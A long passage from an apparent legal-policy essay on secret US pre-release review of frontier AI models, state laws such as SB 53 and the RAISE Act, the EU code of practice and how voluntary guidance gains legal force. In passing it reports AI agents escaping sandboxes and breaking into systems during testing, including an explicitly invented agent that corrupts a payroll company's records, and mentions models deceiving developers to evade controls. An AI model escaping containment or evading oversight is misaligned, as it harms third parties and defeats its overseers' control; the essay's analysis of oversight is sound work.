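
On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework on time but wouldn't publish it. An official told Axios that even when things were unclassified, officials would not necessarily "broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*). Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft.

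The next day, officials went through the text with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, as Forlini (2026) reported in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. The companies that attended agreed to the arrangement, according to Fortune (2026). Stan (2026) argued in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that the secrecy favours large companies because open-source developers were mostly absent from the preview.

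Most public information about the framework's contents comes from people briefed on those meetings, who spoke to Axios for *Scoop*. The framework covers closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It does not clearly define either condition. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it. Officials encouraged companies to submit models that were nearly ready for release.

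The framework leaves out open models, which is odd on security grounds because nobody can recall a model once its weights are public. It would also have done little to prevent the break-ins of summer 2026, or the invented one at Osier, because a review shortly before release comes too late to stop accidents in a developer's own tests.

Protect Democracy asked for the framework on 7 August under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives anyone a right to federal records unless an exemption applies. It sued four agencies on 1 September. The government soon released 132 pages, but Marcus (2026) wrote in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that they revealed the framework only "very partly". Protect Democracy then narrowed its request to the most important documents, and on 30 October the government refused to release any of them.

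Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) describes the government's list of what it withheld. Bot Mutiny is a little-known site, but The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* also reported the refusal. One withheld record is the framework itself, which is seven pages long and dated 31 July. Another is a draft of the executive order from May, which the government identified as its record on the framework's legal authority. The other 28 are nearly all emails telling AI developers which trusted partners officials had cleared for early access to a covered model.

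The emails run from 25 June to 17 September, so officials were clearing partners more than a month before the framework existed and continued for weeks after finishing it. The partners came from confidential customer lists submitted to the government. This suggests that developers proposed names and officials decided, which is closer to Axios's account of the GPT-5.6 preview than to OpenAI's.

There is less evidence about how the government handled particular releases. Google said on 21 July that it had given the government early access to its 3.5 Flash Cyber model. Semafor reported that OpenAI had released another model, Astra, by September. The government's descriptions of the emails don't identify the models or companies involved, so outsiders can't tell which releases went through the framework or whether any developer refused.

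The government's reasons for withholding the framework look weak. It claims the national security exemption, which covers only properly classified records, but one of its officials implied in August that the framework was unclassified. Officials may have classified it since. The government also claims the exemption for internal deliberation, but the Supreme Court held in *NLRB v. Sears, Roebuck* (1975) that this exemption does not protect policies an agency has adopted, because Congress wanted to prevent secret law. Officials had also shown the text to companies outside the government. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the exemptions by early November.

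### Licensing or cooperation

The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* that the framework is voluntary in name only. It says the government now decides what standards a powerful model must meet, who gets it early and when the public can have it. It sees the action against Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reached a similar conclusion in June. It accepted that truly dangerous models probably need government oversight, but called the directive an arbitrary form of licensing with no agreed threshold or formal tests.

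The administration describes the arrangement as working with industry on a security problem. According to TechRadar, it has argued that parts of the evaluation must stay secret because the tests could contain classified information. That is a reasonable argument for keeping the benchmark secret, but a poor one for hiding how officials choose trusted partners or what happens to a developer that disagrees with them.

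Firms have accepted parts of the administration's case. OpenAI took part in the process but objected to making it permanent. Anthropic supports a government power to block unsafe releases, but wants a statute that makes the process transparent and fair.

The evidence supports the critics' description of the process better than their account of its motives. Officials asked OpenAI for a restricted release, cleared the recipients and then approved a wider launch. One official told Axios that, before the directive, they had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause its release. The Center for American Progress infers that the administration is punishing companies that refuse its requests. It cites a separate dispute in which the Defense Department has been trying since February to designate Anthropic a "supply chain risk".

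The same events also fit a less hostile explanation, in which officials sincerely thought the models were dangerous, tried persuasion first, and then used the only power they had. The official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. The restrictions ended within three weeks. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action on Mythos may have been legitimate. OpenAI's executives almost certainly noticed what had happened to Anthropic, but no published document shows that they agreed for that reason.

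The officials' motive matters less for the third premise, that firms follow guidance even when the law doesn't require it. Whatever officials intended in June, a developer considering a refusal now knows that officials can take a model off the market in an evening. If the developer cooperates for that reason, its cooperation is weak evidence of what voluntary guidance can achieve without such a power.

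### When a request becomes a threat

The leading American case on this kind of pressure is *Bantam Books v. Sullivan* (1963). Rhode Island had created a commission to protect young people from indecent reading. The commission sent a book wholesaler, Max Silverstein & Sons, lists of titles it found objectionable. It thanked the wholesaler in advance for cooperating and reminded the firm that it could recommend prosecutions. A police officer usually visited soon afterwards to ask what the firm had done, and Silverstein stopped selling the books.

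The state argued that the wholesaler had been free to ignore the advice. The Supreme Court called this naive and held that the commission was running an unconstitutional system of censorship. The commission had no power to punish anyone, but it could threaten people with the powers of prosecutors and police. White House offices may be in a similar position, because they can't block a model's release themselves but the Commerce Department can.

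In *NRA v. Vullo* (2024), the pressure came partly through guidance. After a 2018 school shooting in Florida, New York's financial regulator, Maria Vullo, published letters encouraging banks and insurers to reconsider their ties with the National Rifle Association. The NRA alleged that she had also privately offered to overlook unrelated violations at the insurance market Lloyd's if it stopped insuring gun groups. The Supreme Court unanimously let the claim proceed, holding that officials may try to persuade private firms but may not coerce them into suppressing views the government dislikes. To distinguish persuasion from coercion, lower courts consider how the official worded the request, what power the official had, whether the recipient took it as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. In 2025, an appeals court ruled that Vullo was immune from damages.

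Someone challenging the request to OpenAI would have a strong argument about power, since the directive to Anthropic had come less than two weeks earlier. Altman's post shows that OpenAI did not want the restriction, but nobody has shown that it felt threatened. The wording of the request and any mention of consequences would be the hardest to prove without the communications.

A bigger obstacle is that both cases protect speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a dispute over export controls on encryption, the Sixth Circuit held that computer source code can be protected speech, but selling access to a model on a company's own servers is a different activity. The White House also cited a security risk, not dislike of anything the model might output. The claim would be much stronger if officials made a model's political answers a condition of its release.

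OpenAI has little reason to sue because it agreed. A customer who wanted GPT-5.6 might sue, but in *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), social media users lost because they couldn't show that government pressure had caused the platforms to remove their posts. An OpenAI customer could have stronger evidence of causation, since Altman said publicly what the company would otherwise have done. But the preview lasted only 13 days, and a court might decide that there was no harm left to remedy.

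### What courts can review

Nobody can challenge the executive order itself under the Administrative Procedure Act, because the President is not an "agency" under the Act. The Supreme Court held this in *Franklin v. Massachusetts* (1992), out of respect for the separation of powers. Massachusetts had sued because the Commerce Department counted Americans serving overseas as residents of their home states in the 1990 census, which moved a seat in Congress from Massachusetts to Washington State. The Court held that the state couldn't challenge the department's report to the President under the Act either, because the President had the final say.

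*Franklin* left constitutional claims open, and it does not protect an agency that makes the final decision itself. The NSA director, for example, decides which models are covered. But a court would probably not treat that decision as final agency action, because it has no direct legal consequence if the developer may decline to take part. The same reasoning applies to the request to OpenAI.

Suppose that Tarn, the invented developer, refuses such a request, and the Commerce Department then sends it a directive like Anthropic's. That directive clearly has legal consequences, but the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export-control decisions from notice and comment and from ordinary judicial review. This exemption limited a legal challenge by Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, after the department restricted its access to American goods over alleged forced labour. In 2022 the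 D.C. Circuit held that the company could win only by showing that the department had violated a clear and mandatory limit in the statute.

Tarn might argue that letting a customer use a model over the internet is not an export, because the customer never receives the model. The Commerce Department had taken a similar view of ordinary cloud software. The argument is reasonable, but under the test in *Changji Esquel*, Tarn would have to show more than that its reading of an unclear statute is the better one.

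Tarn's best argument would be that the Constitution entitles it to a fair procedure. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a company with Chinese owners, to give up wind farms near a Navy training site in Oregon. Although a statute barred courts from reviewing his decision, the D.C. Circuit held in 2014 that Ralls should have seen the unclassified evidence and had a chance to answer it.

On the facts alleged in Anthropic's case, Tarn could argue that 90 minutes and an unexplained letter fell short of this standard. The government would reply that it faced an emergency, and that nobody has a vested right to trade with foreigners. Even if Tarn won, it would get only a better explanation and a chance to reply. Anthropic got its models back in 18 days by negotiating, and few lawsuits could have achieved that as quickly.

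### The framework on the five tests

Officials produced the framework quickly, in 60 days, and the companies that saw it agreed to it. As far as outsiders can tell, it was effective at securing cooperation. It does badly on accountability, and its failings there have more than one cause.

| Test | Result | Main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Public text | Fails: the order is public, but the framework and threshold are not | Secrecy |
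| Checkable reasons | Fails: no public reasons for designating a model or clearing a partner | Secrecy |
| A hearing for those affected | Partial: three large developers commented on a draft, but the public could not | Secrecy, and the lack of any duty to consult |
| Independent review | Nearly fails: a court can hear the records suit, but has little power over a request or an export directive | Nonbinding form for requests; the export-control exemption for directives |
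| Consequences for departures | Lopsided: a developer risks losing its market, while officials can drop the framework freely | The threat for developers; nonbinding form for officials |

The framework could be public and still be nonbinding. The October 2026 practices are just as voluntary, and anyone can download them. The White House could publish the framework and keep the benchmark classified. A small developer could then see what the government wanted, and an organisation that officials had passed over as a trusted partner could at least ask why. In Britain, *Lumba* already bars officials from applying a secret policy that contradicts a published one.

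Publication would not make it easier for developers to refuse to join the framework. To do that, the government would have to separate the review from its export-control powers, or say when it would use those powers against a model. For instance, it could promise never to treat a refusal as a reason for a directive, and to give a developer written evidence within days of issuing one. Developers could put political pressure on officials to keep such a promise, but American courts would be unlikely to enforce it if it appeared only in guidance.

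Making the framework binding would help with review and consequences for officials, as long as Congress left the export-control exemption out of the new law. Without such a law, a developer that wants to contest a secret standard may have to refuse the government's request first and risk losing the model.

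## How guidance acquires enforceable effect

The White House framework has no penalties of its own, so developers had to guess whether a refusal would bring an export directive. Legislatures and courts can attach consequences to nonbinding texts more openly. They do so in four ways:

- A statute makes firms publish their own safety rules and obey them.
- A regulator accepts a text as one way of meeting a binding duty.
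- A statute gives a defence to firms that follow a text.
- A court admits a text as evidence of what a careful firm would have done, or of deception by a firm that falsely claimed to follow it.

### California's duty to keep a published promise

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an unofficial copy in a database of AI laws, the Act covers anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, those whose corporate group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

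A large developer must publish a safety framework and comply with it. The framework must describe the developer's approach to ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the use of outside evaluators and the risks of using its own models internally. It only has to cover catastrophic risk, which means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of a listed kind, such as an unsupervised cyberattack.

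NIST's guidance falls under the first of the ten subjects, how the developer incorporates "national standards, international standards, and industry-consensus best practices". The developer has to describe its approach but doesn't have to adopt any particular standard. Tarn, the invented developer, could probably satisfy this by writing that it reviews NIST's publications and adopts the practices it finds suitable. If Tarn wrote instead that it runs every long agent test through a monitored gateway, doing so would become a legal duty, but only for Tarn.

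This gives developers a reason to promise little. Their frameworks were already weakest on commitments that would restrict them, and their lawyers now have grounds to remove those that remain.

Breaking a framework carries a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category, and a much smaller share for the leading ones. Only the state attorney general can sue for the penalty. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that fails to report an incident breaks the Act but can't be fined under it.

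A large developer must review its framework every year. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new text and a justification. Nobody has to approve the change, and the Act sets no standard for the justification. Developers also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or how they manage it, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith.

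Federal guidance can replace one part of the Act, its incident-reporting requirements. A developer normally has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The Office may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are about as strict as the Act's, or stricter. A developer can then declare that it will follow the federal document instead, and if it fails to meet that document's standards, it violates California law.

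Voluntary federal guidance could therefore bind a developer under California law once the developer had chosen to follow it. The October 2026 document's practice on notifying government might qualify, because the Act covers documents that only state standards. The Office would first have to find the practice as strict as California's own deadlines.

### New York and Illinois

New York and Illinois have copied most of this. Governor Hochul signed the final version of New York's law on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July. The table draws on the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the comparison in Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

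| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027; framework and audit duties in January 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Registration with the state | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
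| What federal guidance can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting, with copies to the state | Possibly audits and risk assessments too |

New York's new office in the Department of Financial Services can also make rules. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that the office may add reporting and publication requirements. It can therefore tighten the law without a new statute, which California's emergency office mostly can't do.

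The audit requirement in Illinois is the bigger departure. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports that lawmakers in both California and New York included outside evaluation in their bills but later removed it. In Illinois, the developer and its auditor cannot have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the result. The auditor must see unredacted documents, assess the company's internal controls and explain any material departure from the Act. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

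An auditor could find problems that a published policy doesn't show, for instance that nobody reads the logs Tarn's gateway keeps. But auditors will measure each developer against its own framework, so a vague framework will be easy to satisfy. Latham & Watkins also expects few people to qualify as auditors at first, because financial auditors tend to lack technical knowledge and AI safety researchers have rarely done formal audits.

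### Anthropic's withdrawn promise

On 24 February 2026, less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, the safety framework it first published in 2023. The old policy publicly committed Anthropic not to train or deploy models that could cause catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that this implied Anthropic would pause if it couldn't build the safeguards in time. Version 3.0 dropped that language and turned some of Anthropic's promises, such as security strong enough to stop a foreign state from stealing model weights, into recommendations for the whole industry.

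Anthropic (2026) explained that it often could not tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, that governments had done little, and that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Semafor quotes an executive who saw no sense in unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and added regular risk reports and a list of goals it calls "nonbinding but publicly-declared". Williams and Freund point out that the old promise was weaker than it looked, because a footnote had let Anthropic relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without equivalent ones.

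SB 53 did not prevent Anthropic from removing the pause commitment from its Responsible Scaling Policy in February. Anthropic had put its legal commitments in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and kept the policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. A developer can therefore limit the document that California can enforce to modest promises and make its ambitious ones elsewhere. Even if the pause had been in the compliance framework, Anthropic could have removed it by publishing the new text and a justification within 30 days. It published its reasons for the February change on the same day.

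A developer breaks the law if it leaves a promise in its compliance framework and ignores it. When Anthropic introduced its framework, it wrote that SB 53 ensures such commitments "can't be abandoned quietly". This is accurate, but a developer can still abandon them openly. Williams and Freund, who disliked the change at first, came to think it better to be honest about constraints than to keep commitments that the company won't follow. SB 53 gives developers a financial reason to withdraw such commitments, since breaking one can cost $1 million and withdrawing it costs nothing.

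The law also partly covers the voluntary policy, because the ban on misleading statements applies to anything a developer says about managing catastrophic risk, wherever it says it. But a sincere promise does not become a false statement because the company later changes its mind.

Anthropic issued three more versions of the policy by 26 May, making four in about three months. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies, found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had, like Anthropic, weakened or dropped promises to pause.

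### Enforcement so far

No penalty under SB 53 had become public by early December 2026. The nearest thing to a test case began in February, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" risk for cybersecurity. OpenAI's framework required extra safeguards against misbehavior by models rated at that level. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, said OpenAI had released the model without them.

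Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reported OpenAI's reply that the safeguards were necessary only if a model also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. The company called its own wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the point in the safety report it published with the model. It conceded that it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on proxy tests. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode thought the framework wasn't ambiguous at all.

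Scalia's complaint that *Auer* rewarded vague drafting applies more strongly to SB 53, because the regulated company writes the text. A court would have no reason to defer to OpenAI's reading. The attorney general could also argue that a "clarification" that removes a safeguard is a material change, which requires a published justification. If a developer could cure any breach by reinterpreting its framework on release day, the duty to comply would mean very little. The attorney general's office would not tell Nolan whether it was investigating.

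The break-in at Hugging Face did not trigger the Act's reporting duty. A critical safety incident has to involve death or injury, catastrophic harm, or a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. Nobody died in the break-in, and the damage was far below $1 billion. The break-in at Osier, the invented payroll company, would fall outside the Act for the same reason. KQED adds that the Act excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but that is debatable, because the exclusion covers tests designed to provoke deception of the developer and OpenAI was testing hacking.

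OpenAI disclosed the event anyway, and in August it asked California to strengthen the law it had lobbied against a year earlier. An expert told Fortune (2026) that tougher rules might also hold back OpenAI's competitors. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, the company is rewriting its own safety rules.

State attorneys general can also use other laws. On 4 August several of them wrote to OpenAI about the hack (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). California's attorney general had sent xAI a cease-and-desist letter in January over sexualised images of real people made by its chatbot, and he was building an AI accountability programme, according to Reuters' *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation* (2026). He could act quickly because anyone could see the alleged harm, whereas to enforce a safety framework he has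 to find out what happened inside a company.

### The EU code of practice

The European Union starts with binding duties in its AI Act of 2024, which requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to evaluate the models, assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. The Act presumes systemic risk when training uses more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold. CSIS notes that the EU rules also cover more kinds of harm than any American state's, including large-scale manipulation and violations of rights.

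Those duties are too general for an engineer to work from, so the Act provides for a code of practice that fills in the detail. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, appointed independent experts to lead the drafting. Nearly a thousand companies, academics, civil society groups and others took part, and the experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025. The final code appeared on 10 July 2025, ten weeks after the legal deadline. Drafting took about ten months, far less than the American cyber-reporting rule took, and affected people could comment before the text was final.

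The code has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the first to sign. xAI signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act.

Signing is optional, but a provider that signs may rely on the code to show that it complies with the Act. The Commission has said it will focus on whether signatories keep to the code, and it must take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Signing doesn't create a legal presumption that the provider complies. The Act reserves that for formal European standards, which take longer to write.

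A provider that doesn't sign the code has to show that it complies by other adequate means. In its guidelines, the Commission suggests that the provider compare its measures with the code and explain the gaps, and warns that non-signatories may receive more requests for information. Meta can therefore avoid the code's commitments by not signing, but will still have to answer questions based on the code. This arrangement is close to the British duty to have regard to guidance.

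Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, order a provider to reduce a risk, and restrict or withdraw a model from the European market. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €10 billion, the maximum is €300 million, several hundred times California's maximum for one violation. Breaking the code isn't itself an offence, so the Commission has to prove a breach of the Act.

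The AI Office can invite the drafters to revise the code, but the Act sets no timetable for this. Part of the safety chapter becomes stricter without a revision. It commits signatories to adopt a "state-of-the-art" safety framework (quoted in METR, 2025), which the code defines as going beyond best practice, so every signatory has to do more as the best companies improve. This keeps the code current, but it leaves signatories unsure what they have promised at any given time.

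### When EU courts review soft law

European lawyers call such texts soft law, and firms that want to challenge them face a version of the American dilemma. In 2014 the Commission recommended ways for member states to protect people who gamble online. Belgium asked the EU courts to annul the recommendation, arguing that it was legislation in disguise. In *Belgium v Commission* (2018), the Court of Justice refused to consider the request. A party can seek the annulment of a recommendation only if its content shows that it is not really a recommendation, and this one used mostly non-mandatory wording and included a statement that it was not binding.

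*FBF v ACPR* (2021) opened another route to judicial review of nonbinding guidance. The European Banking Authority had issued guidelines on how banks should design and sell products to consumers, and the French regulator announced that it would apply them. The French banking federation challenged that announcement in a French court. The Court of Justice held that the federation could not have challenged the guidelines directly, because they were not binding, but that a national court could ask the Court of Justice whether they were valid. It then found that the European Banking Authority had acted within its powers.

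An American court normally ends its review once it finds guidance nonbinding. The Court of Justice held guidance to be nonbinding but still reviewed it in the same case, though only on whether the authority was entitled to issue it.

AI developers may find this path harder to use. The Commission itself enforces the rules for general-purpose models, so there will often be no national decision to challenge. A developer would more likely wait for a fine and appeal to the EU courts, which can reduce or cancel it. But if someone like Osier sued a developer in a German court and relied on the code, the judge could ask the Court of Justice about it.

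### Safe harbours in Texas and Colorado

Some American states reward firms for following guidance instead of punishing them for ignoring it. They most often use NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide published in 2023. A Texas law in force since January 2026 forbids a few practices, such as building an AI system intended to encourage suicide or discriminate unlawfully. The law provides a defence for firms that comply with NIST's framework or another recognised one (Fryc, *Incentives or Obligations*).

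The defence applies only if the firm discovered its own violation, for example through adversarial testing, or through an internal review while substantially complying with the latest version of NIST's guide for generative AI. It also covers only suits by the state attorney general under that Act, so it would not help Tarn against a negligence claim from Osier.

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 went further by requiring firms that used AI for important decisions, such as hiring or lending, to run a risk management programme aligned with NIST's framework, the international standard ISO 42001 or an equivalent. Compliance also gave them a defence. But Fryc reports that the state's AI Policy Working Group later drafted a revision that did not mention outside standards. Under that draft, a firm that had built its programme around NIST's framework would have no defence for having done so.

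Such defences are attractive because they give firms a reason to follow guidance without requiring them to. They also suit smaller firms, which get some certainty without having to litigate what "reasonable" means. However, NIST's framework covers risk management in general and doesn't mention allowlists or gateways, so two honest experts could disagree about whether Tarn "substantially complies". A firm that keeps good records of a poor process may also qualify, in which case the law would reward symbolic compliance.

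Lawmakers have proposed much broader protection. As introduced, Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, a bill separate from the law the state enacted in July, would have shielded developers from liability for "critical harms", defined as disasters that kill or seriously injure at least 100 people or cause at least $1 billion in damage. A developer would have qualified if it had not acted intentionally or recklessly and had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. If it already had a similar protocol, it could have qualified by agreeing to be bound by the safety requirements in the EU's code. People harmed by a developer that was careless but not reckless would then have borne losses that they can now recover under negligence law.

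Anthropic (2026) took the opposite position in its June proposal for a federal law, writing that compliance with the federal regime should not by itself give a developer immunity, a safe harbour or a presumption against liability under state law. A milder approach is a rebuttable presumption, which Fryc finds in a Washington State bill. A deployer that followed the guidance would start with an advantage, but its opponent could still prove that the guidance hadn't been enough.

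### Guidance as evidence of reasonable care

Courts can give guidance some effect without a statute. In a negligence case, the jury must decide what a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have done, and a published recommendation can help them decide. Fryc cites *Elledge v. Richland/Lexington School District Five* (2000), in which a child broke her leg on a school's climbing bars. The trial judge kept the federal Consumer Product Safety Commission's playground guidelines from the jury. South Carolina's Court of Appeals held that the jury should have seen them, although they did not bind the school. A federal court in Florida wrote in 2012 that advisory guidelines, "while not conclusive, are admissible as bearing on the standard of care".

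Osier could use the October practices against Tarn in the same way. Tarn ran its test without an allowlist or a gateway a few weeks after the agencies published recommendation 1.5. The Justice Department restricts how its own lawyers use guidance in court, but those restrictions don't apply to Osier, a private plaintiff.

Tarn could argue that the document was voluntary and that few developers had adopted it, but the second argument might not help much. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), tugs without working radios missed a storm warning and lost their barges off the New Jersey coast. Judge Learned Hand held these tugs' owners liable even though most tug owners didn't supply radios at the time, because a whole industry can be too slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

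Following the guidance wouldn't have guaranteed Tarn protection from liability either. In *Flax v. DaimlerChrysler* (2008), a minivan seat that met the federal strength standard collapsed in a crash and killed a baby. Tennessee's Supreme Court upheld punitive damages because the company had known about the danger. A developer that had an allowlist but knew its model could bypass it would be in a similar position.

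Because the agencies gave no reasons for recommendation 1.5, Osier would need an expert witness to explain why a gateway is worth the cost. If NIST published a looser Ver 1.1 in January, Tarn would offer it as proof that Ver 1.0 was too strict. Osier could answer that only Ver 1.0 was available to Tarn in November, and a careful judge would probably agree that it is the relevant version.

Besides proving carelessness, Osier must show that Tarn owed it a duty, that a watched gateway would have stopped the agent in time, and that Osier's loss is a kind the law compensates. The 4,000 employees who got their pay late would find the last point harder to prove, because American courts often refuse negligence claims for purely financial harm. Different juries could also reach different conclusions about the same recommendation, which leaves other developers unsure what it requires of them.

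### False claims to follow guidance

A firm that falsely claims to follow voluntary guidance may break the law on deception. In January 2014 the Federal Trade Commission settled with twelve companies that claimed to belong to a voluntary privacy arrangement between the United States and the EU after letting their certifications lapse. The settlements barred the companies from making such false claims again but didn't fine them.

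Claims to the government itself can cost more. Pennsylvania State University's contracts with the Defense Department and NASA required it to protect sensitive information with controls from a NIST publication. In 2024 the university paid $1.25 million to settle allegations that it had not put some of them in place and had misstated when it would do so. A former chief information officer of its research laboratory had brought the case. NIST publishes those controls as guidance, but they become binding on a contractor that agrees to them in a contract.

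If Tarn's website had falsely claimed that its agent tests followed the *Key Practices*, the Federal Trade Commission or a state attorney general could have acted without proving that the practices were wise or that anyone was hurt. Osier would have gained less, because it had never read the website or bought anything from Tarn. Firms can also avoid this kind of liability by saying nothing. SB 53 partly addresses this by requiring large developers to publish something about their approach to outside standards and prohibiting them from misleading anyone about it.

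### Laws that adopt guidance "as amended"

If Congress required developers to follow the October practices "as amended", NIST and its partners could change developers' legal obligations at any time without a vote in Congress. If Congress named Ver 1.0 instead, developers would have to follow that version until Congress acted again, no matter how many new models had got past its safeguards.

Texas's defence depends on the latest edition of NIST's guide, so a firm could lose the defence because NIST revised the guide. The Illinois liability bill did not specify a version of the EU code. On one reading, a group of experts in Brussels could have changed who can recover damages in Illinois by revising the code.

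State courts disagree about whether a legislature may give legal force to future editions of a private organization's guide. A 1996 Pennsylvania law had doctors rate injured workers' impairment using the "most recent edition" of an American Medical Association guide. The guide was in its fourth edition then and had reached its sixth when a doctor rated Mary Ann Protz as 10% impaired, low enough to limit her benefits. In *Protz* (2017), the state's Supreme Court struck the provision down because the legislature had delegated its power to a private body without setting standards or safeguards. Lawmakers responded in 2018 by naming the sixth edition in the law. New Mexico's Supreme Court had upheld similar wording in *Madrid v. St. Joseph Hospital* (1996), partly because the association revised its guide for medical reasons and not to influence workers' claims.

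A court might trust NIST more than a private association because NIST is a public body, but a Texas firm can't vote out the people who revise its guide. If a federal statute made each new version binding on developers, that version would have the force of law, and a court would probably require notice and comment unless Congress had excused NIST from it. When a state adopts the same text, NIST has no such duty, because its document is still only guidance under federal law. A revision could therefore change Tarn's and Osier's rights without either government having to hear from them.

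Federal agencies that cite outside texts in regulations have to name a particular edition. The Defense Department's contracts instead required suppliers to follow whichever version of NIST's security controls was current when the department invited bids. In May 2024, days before NIST issued Revision 3, the department told its contracting officers to keep using Revision 2. This spared suppliers a sudden change but prevented the first automatic update that would have mattered much.

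A 2018 Ohio law gives businesses a defence to some lawsuits over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as NIST's. When NIST revises its framework, businesses have a year to conform to the new version. A year is too long for AI containment, but a legislature could create a similar defence with a shorter deadline.

California's rule on incident reporting also guards against the new version being weaker. The Office of Emergency Services must revoke its designation of a federal document that no longer meets the state's own requirements. Federal agencies therefore cannot lower the minimum set by the legislature, and the office is responsible for noticing if they weaken a designated document. California is even more cautious about updating its definitions of "frontier model" and "frontier developer". Its Department of Technology will recommend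 updates every year, starting by January 2027, but only the legislature can make them.

A legislature could combine these ideas by treating new versions differently depending on whom they help. A developer could meet its statutory duty by following a new version as soon as it came out. The new version would count against developers that didn't follow it only after a state official had published reasons, taken comments for a few weeks and adopted it. Osier would still be exposed if the new version were too lax, so it would need a right to ask the official to reject it. The official would need staff who could tell whether Osier was right.

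## Who writes living guidance, who sees it and who can object

An official who decides whether a new version of guidance counts against developers has a good deal of power over Tarn, the invented developer, and Osier, the payroll company whose records Tarn's agent corrupted. Neither elected that official, and no legislature voted on the text. The people who write and adopt living guidance therefore need some other basis for their authority.

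Part of that claim comes from publishing the text, giving reasons and hearing the people it affects. Who writes it also matters. Advice on containing AI agents is worth less if its authors depend on the developers for money or information, or could lose their jobs for writing something the White House dislikes.

### Publicity and constancy

In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the Harvard law professor Lon Fuller told the story of King Rex, who tries to reform his country's laws and fails in eight ways. Fuller drew eight conditions from these failures. Laws should be general, public, prospective, clear, consistent with each other, possible to obey and reasonably stable, and officials should follow the laws they have announced. He argued that a government that failed completely on any one of these had not made law at all.

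Fuller thought laws were worth publishing even if only one person in a hundred took an interest, because others copy the people who know the rules, and because critics can check whether officials follow them. The White House hasn't published its review framework, so a developer that missed the August briefings can't copy anyone, and outsiders can't check whether officials cleared trusted partners consistently.

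Living guidance seems to conflict most with constancy. One of Rex's failures was to amend his code so often that his subjects could not plan around it. Fuller compared this to retroactive law, since both disrupt plans people made under the old rules. But he also thought constancy was the condition least suited to a constitutional guarantee, presumably because governments sometimes have to change the law quickly.

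On this account, the number of versions matters less than how long people need to adapt to each one. Tarn could install a monitored gateway in days, so monthly changes to the advice on gateways would be only a nuisance. It can't recreate early checkpoints of a model five months into training, so a single change to the advice on checkpoints could wreck its plans. Fuller was also writing about rules that people must obey. Advice that a firm can safely ignore doesn't disrupt its plans, however often officials revise it, but few firms can safely ignore advice from a regulator whose approval they need.

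### Guidance as a limit on officials

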